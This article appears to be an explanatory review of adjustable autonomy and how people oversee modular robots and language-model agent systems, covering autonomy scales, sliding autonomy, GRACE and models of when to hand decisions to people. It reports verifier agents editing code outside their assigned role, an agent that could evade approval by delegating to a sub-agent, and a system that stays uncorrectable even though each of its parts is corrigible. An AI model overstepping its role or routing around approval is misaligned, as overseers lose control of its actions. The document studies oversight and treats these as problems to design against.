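# Human control of modular AI systems through adjustable autonomy and explained signals

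## Modules, signals and levels of autonomy

Adjustable autonomy is a way of designing automated systems so that the share of decisions left to the machine can change while the system runs. The idea comes from robotics and control engineering, where people supervised machines on the seabed or in space, and it now extends to software agents built on language models. Many of these systems have several parts that each make their own decisions. For example, one part of a robot recognises objects and another plans a route, or one language model writes a plan that a second model carries out. A person can take over the whole system or only one part, and needs some understanding of what the parts pass to one another to do either well.

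### A hospital robot and its parts

A robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards might have software with three modules. A module is a part of an AI system that takes inputs, makes its own decision or estimate, and passes the result on. Another component, the arbitrator, combines the modules' outputs into one action. The operator, who supervises the system and can take over its decisions, sits in a control room on another floor.

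| Part | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Perception module | Camera images, laser distance readings | A list of nearby objects, with a position and a probability for each |
| Route-planning module | The delivery order, a map of the building, perception's list of objects | A route through corridors and lifts, with an expected arrival time |
| Motion module | The next point on the route, nearby objects, current wheel speed | A proposed speed and steering angle for the next second |
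| Arbitrator | The outputs of all three modules, commands from the operator | One command to the wheels; status reports and requests to the operator |

A signal is anything one module passes to another. Suppose a robot meets a bed standing across a corridor. The perception module sends a probability of 0.7 that the object is a bed and 0.2 that somebody is standing behind it. The route planning module marks the corridor "blocked" and proposes a detour by lift that adds six minutes. The motion module, still using the old route, proposes moving forward slowly. The robot cannot do both, so the arbitrator halts it and alerts the operator.

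The operator can read these signals because engineers fixed the meaning of each number and label in advance. Signals learned during training are harder to read. For example, the perception module might also pass the motion module a list of several hundred numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. In systems made of language models, the signals are mostly sentences, which anyone can read, but they may still leave out what drove the decision.

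An autonomy level is how much a system or module may decide and do without a person. Different modules in the robot can have different levels. Perception can run unattended while route planning waits for approval before it sends the robot through a ward at night. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of arrangement, in which the user can take or give up control over some or all subsystems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, from how well the agent performs on tests. A hospital may require a signature for every route from an excellent planner, while a poor planner may run alone because nobody considered supervising it.

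### The same robot as a single block

Engineers could instead train one neural network to turn camera images and a delivery order into wheel commands. The operator could still stop the robot or drive it by hand, but would have no route to read in advance and no way to replace the route while leaving obstacle avoidance on. Researchers can probe the network's internal activity, but no engineer designed that activity as messages between parts with known jobs.

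Modules give an overseer places to intervene and signals to read. At the blocked corridor, the operator can check the perception module's estimate against the camera picture, see that a porter is already moving the bed, and overrule only the detour, leaving perception and motion to run as before. In software, a drawn plan is the equivalent of the route on the screen. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) represents the work of several language-model agents as a graph so that a person can correct the plan. Each subtask is a node, and a link shows where one subtask needs data from another.

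Dividing work among modules has drawbacks, some of which *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured on software tasks. The researchers split each task among three language-model agents and enforced the split through operating-system permissions. The planner could read the full requirements but not touch the code. The executor could edit and run code but saw only a brief. The verifier could read the requirements and the executor's evidence, and gave the final verdict. On 155 tasks, with the same model in every role, the team scored on average only 0.5 points more than one agent with full access, a difference well within chance. The team gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, but lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points on the three-fifths where the single agent did best. Noise alone would produce some of this spread, because the researchers sorted the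 tasks by the same single-agent scores that they then compared with the team's.

In a set of 792 runs, the planner's messages contained on average 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, and the executor's inputs and outputs contained 24%. These percentages include only terms repeated literally, so the modules may have passed on more of the requirements in other words. Still, information can be lost at the same boundary where an overseer can read the signals between modules. A robot's perception module can lose information in the same way when it reduces a crowded corridor to a list of objects.

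### From undersea arms to language-model agents

The best-known way of grading autonomy comes from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a human operator controls such a vehicle, and especially its mechanical arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Their report contains a ten-step scale, which later writers usually quote in roughly this form:

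| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out that suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
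| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The small step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in practice because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. At level 5, the robot by the blocked corridor proposes taking the lift and waits for approval, so the medicines are delayed if the operator is away. At level 6, it announces that it will take the lift and goes after twenty seconds unless the operator objects. At levels 7 to 9, the machine acts on its own, and the levels differ only in what the person is told. The scale therefore combines two separate questions, who makes the decision and who is informed of it. It also gives one number for what may be many separate decisions, so later researchers split automation into four functions and graded each one separately.

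Engineers in the same years also distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer work on a task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task to the other. Trading control could be physically awkward. With one supervisory manipulator built at MIT, the operator could take over a remote arm mid-task by pulling on a control stick, but by then the stick and the arm were usually in different positions, and the operator had to correct the mismatch before continuing. By the late 1990s, roboticists were tying levels of control to layers of software. An operator who guided a robot through a task worked at the skill layer, which handled actions such as grasping or avoiding obstacles, while one who drove it fully by hand bypassed the software and commanded the motors directly.

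At about that time, systems began to choose when to hand control to a person. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, cite work from 1998 on long space missions, in which a system hands over a decision if a wrong choice could do serious harm. Their own system, Electric Elves, ran for more than six months at a research institute of the University of Southern California. Each researcher had a software proxy called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Friday tracked people partly through handheld computers with satellite positioning, and often lacked information about where its user was or what the user intended. The user could supply this information but would not tolerate constant questions, so Friday planned a sequence of transfers of control in advance to determine when asking was worth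 the interruption. Users soon wanted a say in this, and the researchers added constraints that let a user forbid or require an action. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, an article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, describes a wider disagreement at the time between people who wanted agents to automate users' needs entirely and people who wanted to leave decisions with the user.

Language-model agents have brought back the division into parts, which are now named for their roles. In March 2026 Anthropic described a system for coding sessions of several hours, with a planner, a generator that writes the program and an evaluator. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) specifies what each part receives in a similar design. The planner gets the original question, the current task and summaries of finished work, and returns either an instruction to do the task directly or a set of smaller tasks. The verifier gets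 the proposed answer, the objective and the supporting reports, and returns a verdict. An orchestrator, the usual name for an arbitrator in such systems, sits between them, reads the incoming reports and chooses whether to dispatch another agent, wait or stop.

Some designs have no arbitrator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that call one another directly, as well as "handoffs", in which one agent passes control and the whole conversation to another. An overseer of such a system has no single point at which to read all the traffic or halt it.

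The signals can also omit some of the reasoning behind them. *MadAgents* (2026) has the orchestrator name a recipient and give a brief reason in its message, but keeps the model's longer private reasoning out of the shared conversation. Including that reasoning led the orchestrator to keep calling the same agent with nearly identical instructions. The private reasoning may contain the orchestrator's plan for its next few steps, which a person who reads only the shared conversation will miss.

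Giving a component a role does not make it a separate module. When Kim and colleagues assigned the three roles only through written instructions, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times. With enforced permissions, the count fell to 72. The share of tasks passed barely changed, so nobody would have noticed the difference from the results alone. Without enforced permissions, an operator may be trusting a verifier to judge work that it partly wrote.

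### What the terms mean

Scales for these newer agents tend to name each level after a role, but the same name can mean different things on different scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels named after what the user does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user directs the agent's work at the lowest level and only watches at the highest. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels for sorting company systems by risk, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. But *Defining AI Agents* also includes a scale named after what the AI does. The "consultant" at level 2 of that scale is a machine that contributes when a person calls on it, while the "consultant" at level 3 of the user-role scale is a person whom the machine consults while it leads. "Operator" is also ambiguous. The hospital's operator,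 who mostly monitors and sometimes approves, would count as an observer or approver on the user-role scale. Here, "operator" means the person who supervises and can take over, at any level.

Papers define the terms for changing autonomy levels differently, so a reader who applies one paper's definitions to another may mistake who can change the level. In *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2024) reviewed 38 papers on robots that combine a moving base with an arm, and sorted the designs by who may change the level. They call a system adjustable if only the human can, sliding if the machine can, and mixed-initiative if both can. They use "variable autonomy" as the umbrella term. Methnani and colleagues treat "variable" and "adjustable" as synonyms. Scerri and colleagues use "adjustable" mainly for agents that hand decisions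 to people, which is close to what the 2024 review calls sliding.

From here on, adjustable autonomy means any design in which autonomy levels can change during operation, whoever starts the change. Mixed initiative is the narrower case in which both the person and the machine may start it. A transfer of control occurs when a decision passes from the machine to the person or back. When the operator steers the hospital robot while its software makes the turns gentler to avoid a wall, the two share control and no transfer occurs.

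None of these arrangements guarantees that the person has any real influence. Methnani and colleagues argue that human presence alone is not meaningful control, since a person can have too little information to act sensibly, or can control one part of the system while another part makes the decision that matters. The hospital's operator may have a working joystick and a live camera picture and still not know that the robot has stopped because two modules disagree. Designers therefore have to consider who decides at each moment together with what the person must know about the signals between the modules.

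## Setting autonomy module by module

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replaced the ten-step scale's single number for a whole system with a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A system can then gather and analyse information unaided while a person makes every decision.

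In the hospital robot, the cameras and laser gather information, the perception module analyses it, the route-planning module decides and the motion module acts. The match is rough, since the motion module also makes small decisions about steering. A hospital might choose these levels, numbered as on the ten-step scale:

| Function | Part of the robot | Level | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
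| Gathering information | Cameras and laser | 8 | Opens the live picture when needed |
| Analysing it | Perception module | 7 | Sees each list of objects after the module has sent it on |
| Deciding | Route-planning module | 5 at night, 6 by day | Approves every night route; has twenty seconds to veto a daytime route |
| Acting | Motion module | 8 | Looks up speeds if curious; can stop the robot |

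With these settings, the operator approves routes at night, and twelve deliveries bring at least twelve requests. None of the requests is about steering, because it changes too quickly for a person to approve. The settings also determine which errors the operator can catch in time. A bad night route waits for approval, but an object's misidentification goes straight to the route planner. The operator may then approve a sensible-looking detour around a bed that isn't there, so approving the decision protects the ward only if the operator can also check the analysis behind it.

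### Taking over a layer or half a task

Robot software often has layers. An upper layer plans, a middle layer puts tasks in order and tracks their progress, and a lower layer runs the motors and sensors. An operator can in principle replace one layer while the others keep running, but they still need whatever the replaced layer supplied.

*A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Cucco and Fisher, shows how much work such a replacement involves. In their example, a robot arm repeatedly fails to pick up an object, and a supervising program concludes that the camera is probably at fault. The program switches to two less precise cameras, lowers the recorded accuracy of the vision component, and checks whether its plans still work with the less precise images. A program makes the replacement because the design is meant for places such as nuclear sites, where people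 often cannot intervene. A person who replaces a module must do the same work. If the hospital's operator takes over from the perception module by watching the camera picture, the route planner still needs a list of objects with positions and probabilities, so the operator needs some way to enter one.

Sellner, Heger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University divided control more finely, by splitting single tasks. Their 2006 paper, *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, describes experiments in which three robots built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried the cameras, another braced the connectors, and the third inserted the beams. The software split nearly every task into an action part and a monitoring part, and either the software or a person could handle each part.

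The split let the operator and the software each do what they were better at. The software was good at docking a beam but could not always determine when it had finished, because the remaining gap was about the size of the error in its camera measurements. An operator watching the video could often judge this better. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the operator, who had a better idea of where to look, aimed the camera, and the software reported when it had detected the marker. The software controlled the robot's wheels throughout.

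The researchers called this sliding autonomy and tested two versions of it. In the system-initiative version, the operator worked on something else with the screen off and could step in only after the software sent a help request. In the mixed-initiative version, the operator watched constantly and could also step in at any time. The team compared the two versions with full autonomy and full remote control, counting each side of the square as one run.

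| Mode | Who can start a transfer | Success rate | Average time, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nobody | 75% | About 438 seconds |
| System-initiative | The software | Above full autonomy for one operator, not for the other | Between 437 and 492 seconds |
| Mixed-initiative | Either | Generally between system-initiative and remote control | Between 437 and 492 seconds |
| Full remote control | Nobody; the operator does everything | 96% | 729 to 911 seconds, depending on the operator |

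Sliding autonomy kept most of the speed of full autonomy and recovered some of the reliability of remote control. The evidence on reliability is weaker because full autonomy and remote control were tested in 24 runs each. Their success rates of 75% and 96% amount to about six failures and one, and some of that difference could be due to chance. Both operators were members of the project. The researchers had wanted to use newcomers, but after 14 hours of training the newcomers were still three times slower than the experts. A hospital that hires operators would probably see less benefit, at least at first.

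The times also leave out failed runs, which makes full autonomy look faster than it is. If a failed autonomous attempt took as long as a successful one and the robots then tried again, each finished side would take about 584 seconds on average, which is still faster than remote control.

One operator did no better than full autonomy when restricted to answering the robots' requests for help. Robots can request help only with failures they detect, so a robot that wrongly registers a beam as docked won't ask. Workload under sliding autonomy was roughly half that of remote control, although one operator rated the system-initiative version as much more demanding, probably because of constant interruptions. Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, also report near-autonomous speed, near-remote-control reliability and lower workload, but both worked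 on the larger study, so their result is not independent support.

### Who sets the level

The Carnegie Mellon software gave each attempt at a task to whichever party it predicted would finish sooner. An operator could not effectively refuse a task, because if they handed it back, the software repeated its comparison and would very likely return it at once.

In *Negotiating Control*, Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou (2024) propose a "negotiation module" to settle such disputes. It takes input from a fast controller, trained by trial and error to earn rewards, and from a slower reasoner that applies rules written in formal logic. Suppose the hospital robot's controller selects driving on, a rule forbids passing so close to a patient's bed, and the operator wants to take over with the joystick. The negotiation module would resolve the conflict and set the autonomy level, with the operator taking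 part through an interface. The operator's actions while in control would become training data, used for instance to mark situations as unsafe if they led people to take over.

The proposal is short and includes no experiment. It also leaves out the rules of the negotiation, so it is unclear whether the operator always wins. The operator has to win on an emergency stop, and a hospital would do better to keep that command out of the negotiation.

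When software agents work in offices, designers must also decide which person should answer them. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, take human review out of the individual agents and make it a shared service. When a decision needs review, the agent sends the service its current task, proposed action, confidence and constraints. The service finds the right person, contacts them by text message, email or dashboard, and returns the answer. Its designers set when to involve a person, who that is, whether they approve, correct or only monitor, and which channel to use. In the hospital, the service would refer a blocked corridor to the operator and a substituted medicine to a pharmacist.

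A shared service lets the hospital update an approval rule for every robot with one change, but a badly chosen threshold also affects every robot, and an outage leaves them all waiting. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that a decision is safe to automate, though this is weak evidence if reviewers have stopped reading what they approve.

Language-model agents act through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, so their designers have to decide both which tools an agent may use and how independently it may use them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats these as separate decisions and defines five levels of independence. At A0 the agent only observes, at A1 it analyses and proposes, at A2 it acts after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms, and at A3 it acts alone within fixed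 limits. At A4 it may also delegate limited authority to subordinate agents.

Delegation needs its own setting because an agent can use it to get around the others. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent may be free to read stock records but need approval to place an order. If it can pass the order to a sub-agent that needs no approval, the order can go through without any. The software that grants access also has to enforce these restrictions, since Kim and colleagues found that agents often overstepped roles that existed only in their written instructions.

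Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades whole agents by the user's role, and each role brings different ways to intervene:

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Directs the whole task |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan; takes over the agent's work at any time |
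| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or refuses; supplies passwords |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs; uses an emergency off-switch |

Users can lose the ability to take over directly as early as the consultant level, even though they still have a lot of contact with the agent. A hospital that moved its robot from collaborator to consultant might lose joystick control without noticing, because the robot would keep asking questions.

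In this scheme, the user may be an AI. An orchestrator is the user of the sub-agents it calls, so each sub-agent can have an approver even if no person approves anything. Readers who are told that every sub-agent works under approval therefore still need to know who the approver is.

### GRACE

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) separate an agent's reasoning about what it may do from its reasoning about how best to reach its goal. They argue that when a single trained network handles both, nobody can inspect or correct one without the other. Their design, GRACE, puts three modules around an existing agent.

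The Moral Module interprets the situation and sends the other two modules a set of permitted types of action, such as "protect this information" or "report a risk of harm". It can attach its reasons. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses one specific action, such as dialling a particular number, that serves its goal and fits a permitted type. It proposes this action to the Guard, which checks it against the permitted set and releases or blocks it. After a block, the Guard may call for a new decision or suggest an alternative.

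People edit the rules inside the Moral Module. Each rule links a fact to a type of action that the fact favours, and a ranking settles some of the conflicts between rules. A Moral Advisor, who can be one overseer or a committee of experts, reviews the agent's behaviour. If an action was wrong, the advisor reports the action, the type of action the agent should have taken instead, and the reason. The module adds the reason as a new rule and ranks it above the rules that applied in that case, so nobody has to retrain the network.

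Jahn and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes, which rank higher. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The Moral Module classes the patient's location as private and permits only actions that protect it. The Decision-Making Module cannot alert anyone usefully without giving the location, so it does nothing. The Guard allows this because inaction discloses no private information.

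The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm, so the Moral Module adds a third rule in favour of reporting such harms and ranks it above privacy. In the next case, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule supports reporting, while the older rule supports following the patient's wish. The Moral Module has not ranked these two rules against each other, because the case the advisor corrected involved no such wish. It therefore permits both actions, and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them.

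In the worked example, the agent chooses to call for help, and the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service. But the agent was also permitted to stay silent, because one added sentence from the patient again allowed the inaction that the advisor had just condemned. The design is meant to keep moral decisions out of an opaque network, yet the hardest one here is left to that network. The advisor could rank reporting above the patient's wishes, but only after noticing the gap, and GRACE's feedback comes after the agent has acted. A hospital that wanted a person to settle such conflicts beforehand would need to add a rule that the agent asks for human help when two permissions conflict.

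The example shows how one correction becomes one readable rule whose effects a reader can work out by hand, but it contains no measurements. It also assumes that the Moral Module correctly recognises a foreseeable harm in what the patient writes, which may be the harder problem when patients hint at their plans. Jahn and colleagues mention two small working implementations, one for language models. They leave three questions to later work: how much the moral rules slow the agent down, how reliably it follows them, and whether real overseers can give usable advice.

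### What goes wrong with many settings

Three modules with four possible levels each give 64 combinations. If the hospital also separates doing from monitoring, as the Carnegie Mellon team did, and gives each half its own level, there are six settings and 4,096 combinations. Somebody has to rule out the many that make no sense, such as a person approving every wheel command. Testing the rest is slow because a change to one module can alter what another receives. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run. A certificate would need renewing whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. A hospital could reduce this work by offering operators three or four tested combinations, such as "night" and "visiting hours", instead of separate controls.

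A module that waits for a person can also hold up modules that don't need one. Suppose each robot's perception module asks the operator to confirm an object every five minutes, and each answer takes twenty seconds. Ten robots then take up forty seconds of the operator's time every minute. Fifteen take up the whole minute, so the operator can't clear any backlog from further requests. While the robots wait for answers, their route planners and motion modules stand idle, whatever their own autonomy levels. The Carnegie Mellon software had a version of this fault. It did not track how busy the operator was, and could ask one person for help with several tasks at once while the robots waited.

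The system was better at keeping the rest of the team working during a single intervention. While an operator braced a connector by hand, the camera robot watched for the result, and the next tasks began automatically once the connector was in place. The robots stayed coordinated as long as the operator roughly followed the plan, but not if the operator undid earlier work or did tasks in an unexpected order.

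Operators can lose track of which autonomy level a module is on. Bakirtzis and colleagues note that robot operators often have a mistaken picture of how the machine works, which leads some to trust it too much and others to stop using it. Such mistakes are easier to make when settings change during the day. At the end of a night shift, the hospital's operator sees a proposed route through a ward and leaves it unanswered, expecting the robot to wait. But the planner has just switched from level 5, where the robot needs approval to move, to level 6, where it moves unless the operator objects within twenty seconds. The operator doesn't object in time, and the robot sets off.

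A screen that always shows each module's autonomy level would help, but it would also take up attention. In a second experiment, Sellner and colleagues replayed recent camera views and diagrams to people whom the robots had just interrupted for help. More information generally helped people understand the situation more accurately, but past a certain point, absorbing it took more time than it saved in responding.

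The software can also be wrong about the person. Simmons, Singh and colleagues explain in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* that their system assumed that an operator who returned control had finished the task. The operator might instead have given up, done extra work, or left the parts in a position that the next step could not handle. If the hospital's operator drives the robot around a bed and then lets go of the joystick, the route planner needs to check where the robot is before it resumes the old route.

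### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Making each module understandable and open to correction, then joining the modules together, may not make the whole system safe. One argument is that a person can understand every part of a system and every connection between the parts without understanding the whole. For example, an engineer can understand how a transistor works, how transistors form a processor, and how a program on that processor trains a neural network, and still not understand what the trained network is doing.

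The argument also applies to corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown from people. A system may not be corrigible even if each of its parts is. Similarly, someone could inspect every logic gate in a computer and find that each works perfectly, yet learn nothing about whether the program is malicious. Very capable agents might avoid the problem if each could predict how its actions would affect the whole system and wanted that system to stay corrigible. Limited agents cannot make such predictions, so together they may produce a result that none of them would have chosen, as well-meaning employees can. The problem gets harder as the number of parts grows, which counts against plans to make a large system safe by dividing it into tiny pieces that people can check.

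The hospital robot has only three modules and can still fail in this way. Suppose each module obeys a stop command. The operator stops the route planner, which then sends no new routes. But the motion module is designed to keep following the last valid route until a new one arrives, and the arbitrator does not treat the planner's lack of output as a reason to stop the robot. The robot therefore keeps driving despite the operator's correction, even though each module worked as its designers intended.

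The best reply is that transistors are an extreme case. A processor has billions of them, and studying them individually reveals almost nothing about a program's purpose. When a system has only a few modules, each with a defined job and a limited set of messages, the parts can combine badly in far fewer ways, and engineers can test many of them directly. The risk also depends heavily on the signals the modules exchange. The robot's planner and motion module exchange routes in a fixed format, which engineers can specify completely. Language-model agents exchange sentences, which are less precise, and requirements can get lost along the way, as happened in Kim and colleagues' tests.

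This reply supports using fewer modules with stricter messages, but it does not show that combining safe modules produces a safe system. The robot that kept driving needs a stop command that acts on the whole system, placed at the arbitrator because every wheel command passes through it. The corrigibility of the individual modules then matters much less. GRACE's Guard sits at the same point and can block a forbidden action regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

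This kind of checkpoint works for properties that show up in a single action. Suppose the robot finds a corridor blocked and turns towards the lift, finds the lift crowded and turns back, and repeats this for an hour without delivering the medicines. The perception module describes each scene correctly, the planner picks the better route each time, and every wheel command is safe. The fault appears only in the sequence, so a person or a program has to follow the whole delivery to find it.

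## Deciding when to hand a decision to a person

A machine should ask a person to decide when the expected gain from the person's decision exceeds the loss from asking and waiting. Suppose the hospital robot, stopped at the blocked corridor, can choose a detour worth 60 points on a scale of delivery quality. The operator, who can see that a porter is moving the bed, would make a choice worth 100, so asking gains 40 points. If interrupting the operator subtracts 5 points and the delay subtracts 10, the robot should ask. If the ward needs the medicine so urgently that the delay subtracts 50, the robot should take the detour.

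Other rules use only part of this comparison. Some systems ask whenever they are uncertain, without considering whether anyone is likely to answer. Scerri and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work assumed a prompt reply. The calendar assistant LookOut, for example, could act, do nothing or ask the user, but it had no plan for when the user did not respond. Lacking such a plan is tolerable with one person at a workstation, but in a team, everyone else may be waiting for the answer too.

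### A plan for silence

Scerri and colleagues treat a transfer of control as a plan with several steps, such as "ask the operator, wait up to ten minutes, then decide alone". Comparing such plans takes four quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality, $Q$ | Expected value of a decision, counting both the chance of a mistake and its cost | 60 for the robot, 100 for the operator |
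| Response probability, $p(t)$ | How likely a reply is at each moment | Depends on how busy the operator is |
| Wait cost, $W(t)$ | Loss built up by time $t$ while the decision remains unmade | Patients get their medicines late |
| Time-buying action | A step that costs something now but makes further waiting cheaper | Warning the ward that the delivery will be late |

A decision that arrives at time $t$ is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far. The expected utility of a plan is the average of this value over all the times at which the decision might arrive:

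$$EU=\int_0^\infty p(t)\,[\,Q(t)-W(t)\,]\,dt$$

If the robot asks the operator and takes the decision back at time $T$, the integral splits into two parts. One covers replies that arrive before $T$, and the other covers the case where none does:

$$EU(T)=\int_0^T p(t)\,[\,Q_{\text{operator}}-W(t)\,]\,dt+\Pr(\text{no reply by }T)\,[\,Q_{\text{robot}}-W(T)\,]$$

### How long the robot should wait

Suppose the operator's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so a reply is just as likely in the next minute however long the robot has already waited. Suppose also that the penalty for waiting $t$ minutes is $0.2t^2$ points, which is 5 points after five minutes, 20 after ten and 80 after twenty.

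If the robot acts alone at once, it gets 60. If it asks and waits indefinitely, it gets 100 for the operator's decision, minus the average penalty for waiting. The average of $t^2$ for this distribution is 200, so the average penalty is 40 and the robot again gets 60. A robot that could only choose between these two plans would gain nothing on average by asking.

A time limit changes this. Suppose the robot has waited $T$ minutes without a reply. Replies arrive at a rate of one-tenth per minute and each gains 40 points, so waiting gains 4 points per minute. Meanwhile, the wait cost grows by $0.4T$ points per minute. Waiting is worthwhile as long as $0.4T$ is less than 4, which is true until $T=10$. Differentiating the formula for $EU(T)$ gives the same answer:

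$$\frac{dEU}{dT}=e^{-T/10}\,(4-0.4T)$$

This derivative is zero at 10 minutes, positive before and negative after. Integrating it from the starting value of 60 gives $EU(T)=60+4Te^{-T/10}$, which at 10 minutes is $60+40/e$, or about 74.7. The operator replies within 10 minutes about 63% of the time.

The exact time limit matters less than having one. The robot scores 72.1 points if it takes the decision back after 5 minutes and 70.8 if it waits 20. A fixed penalty for interrupting the operator doesn't change the 10-minute limit, but it lowers the value of asking, and the robot shouldn't ask at all if the penalty is more than 14.7 points.

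The best limit on waiting is shorter when people reply more slowly, because each minute of waiting is less likely to bring an answer. If the average reply takes 20 minutes, the robot should wait only 5 minutes, which yields about 64.6. If the average reply takes 5 minutes, it should wait up to 20 minutes, which yields about 90.2.

How long the robot should wait also depends on how the penalty for waiting grows. If the penalty were a steady 2 points per minute, each extra minute would still gain 4 points, so the robot should wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the penalty doesn't accelerate, an agent that has handed over a decision should never take it back.

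Gaining time can improve the plan further. Suppose that after 10 minutes without a reply, the robot can warn the ward, which loses it 5 points. The nurses rearrange their round, and the penalty for waiting goes back to growing as it did at the start. The robot can then wait another 10 minutes on the original terms, for an expected net gain of 9.7 points (14.7 minus the 5 for the warning). It needs to do this only 37% of the time, so the whole plan is worth about 78.3 points. Extra time helps most when a reply is moderately likely, because it makes little difference if the operator nearly always answers quickly or almost never answers.

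The calculation treats the operator's 100 as fixed, although people who have only been monitoring a machine may decide less well when it hands them a decision. It also covers only one decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a person given many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them, so ten robots that each follow the best plan for one robot may overload their shared operator.

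### Electric Elves

The researchers developed this model after an earlier version of Electric Elves, their office system, failed. In that version, each user's software proxy, called Friday, learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (sets of branching yes-or-no rules), one for choosing the action and one for deciding whether to ask the user first.

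At first, a Friday that had asked a question waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock it made several serious mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
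- Another got no answer within five minutes and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The model shows why a single fixed time limit could not work. Users took an average of about five minutes to reply at their workstations, about an hour on a handheld device, and about two days when deciding whether to give a presentation. If reply times are exponentially distributed, 63% of workstation replies arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld replies do. When no reply arrived within the limit, Friday made the decision itself, even if a mistake would have serious consequences.

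The redesign replaced the trees with a Markov decision process, a planning method that weighs each action's immediate drawbacks and the situations it may lead to. The plan for each meeting covered up to 2,800 combinations of facts such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. The system could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend. One plan was to ask the user, wait if no answer came, and later delay the meeting by 15 minutes without permission.

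For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model assigned a value of 14.8 to deciding alone, −277 to asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 to asking and then deciding. For a large meeting where the user was a passive participant and away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone. Friday asked most often when the penalty for rescheduling was moderate. When the penalty was small, Friday could safely reschedule alone, and when it was very large, Friday could safely rule out rescheduling.

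Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. It also chose the presenter in five of seven auctions for research talks, and a person chose in the other two. The new version never repeated the four serious mistakes, and it typically erred by asking a few minutes too early.

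This is good evidence that the redesign was usable, but weaker evidence that the model was the reason. The researchers did not run the two versions side by side, and some of them were also users. They had also set the cost of a fourth delay to infinity, so the new planner could not have delayed a meeting 50 times even if it got everything else wrong. Some people also adapted to the system by coming to meetings a minute or two early so that their Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

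The auctions didn't need the planner because conditions hardly varied between them. The researchers replaced it with three lines of code that asked a person and then decided, and got nearly the same closing times. In simulations with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. A hospital could probably use a fixed limit for routine detours but would need different limits for an urgent drug or a busy night.

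### Learning from approvals and overrides

The model needs an estimate of how good the robot's own decision would be, which is hard to make before the robot has worked in the building. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the robot learns this from how people respond to it.

Their system has four autonomy levels: a person does the task by hand, approves each action beforehand, watches and can override the robot, or is not involved. The robot estimates how often the person would approve, refuse or override an action in each situation. It then plans its actions and autonomy levels to minimise the total expected cost, which includes the person's help.

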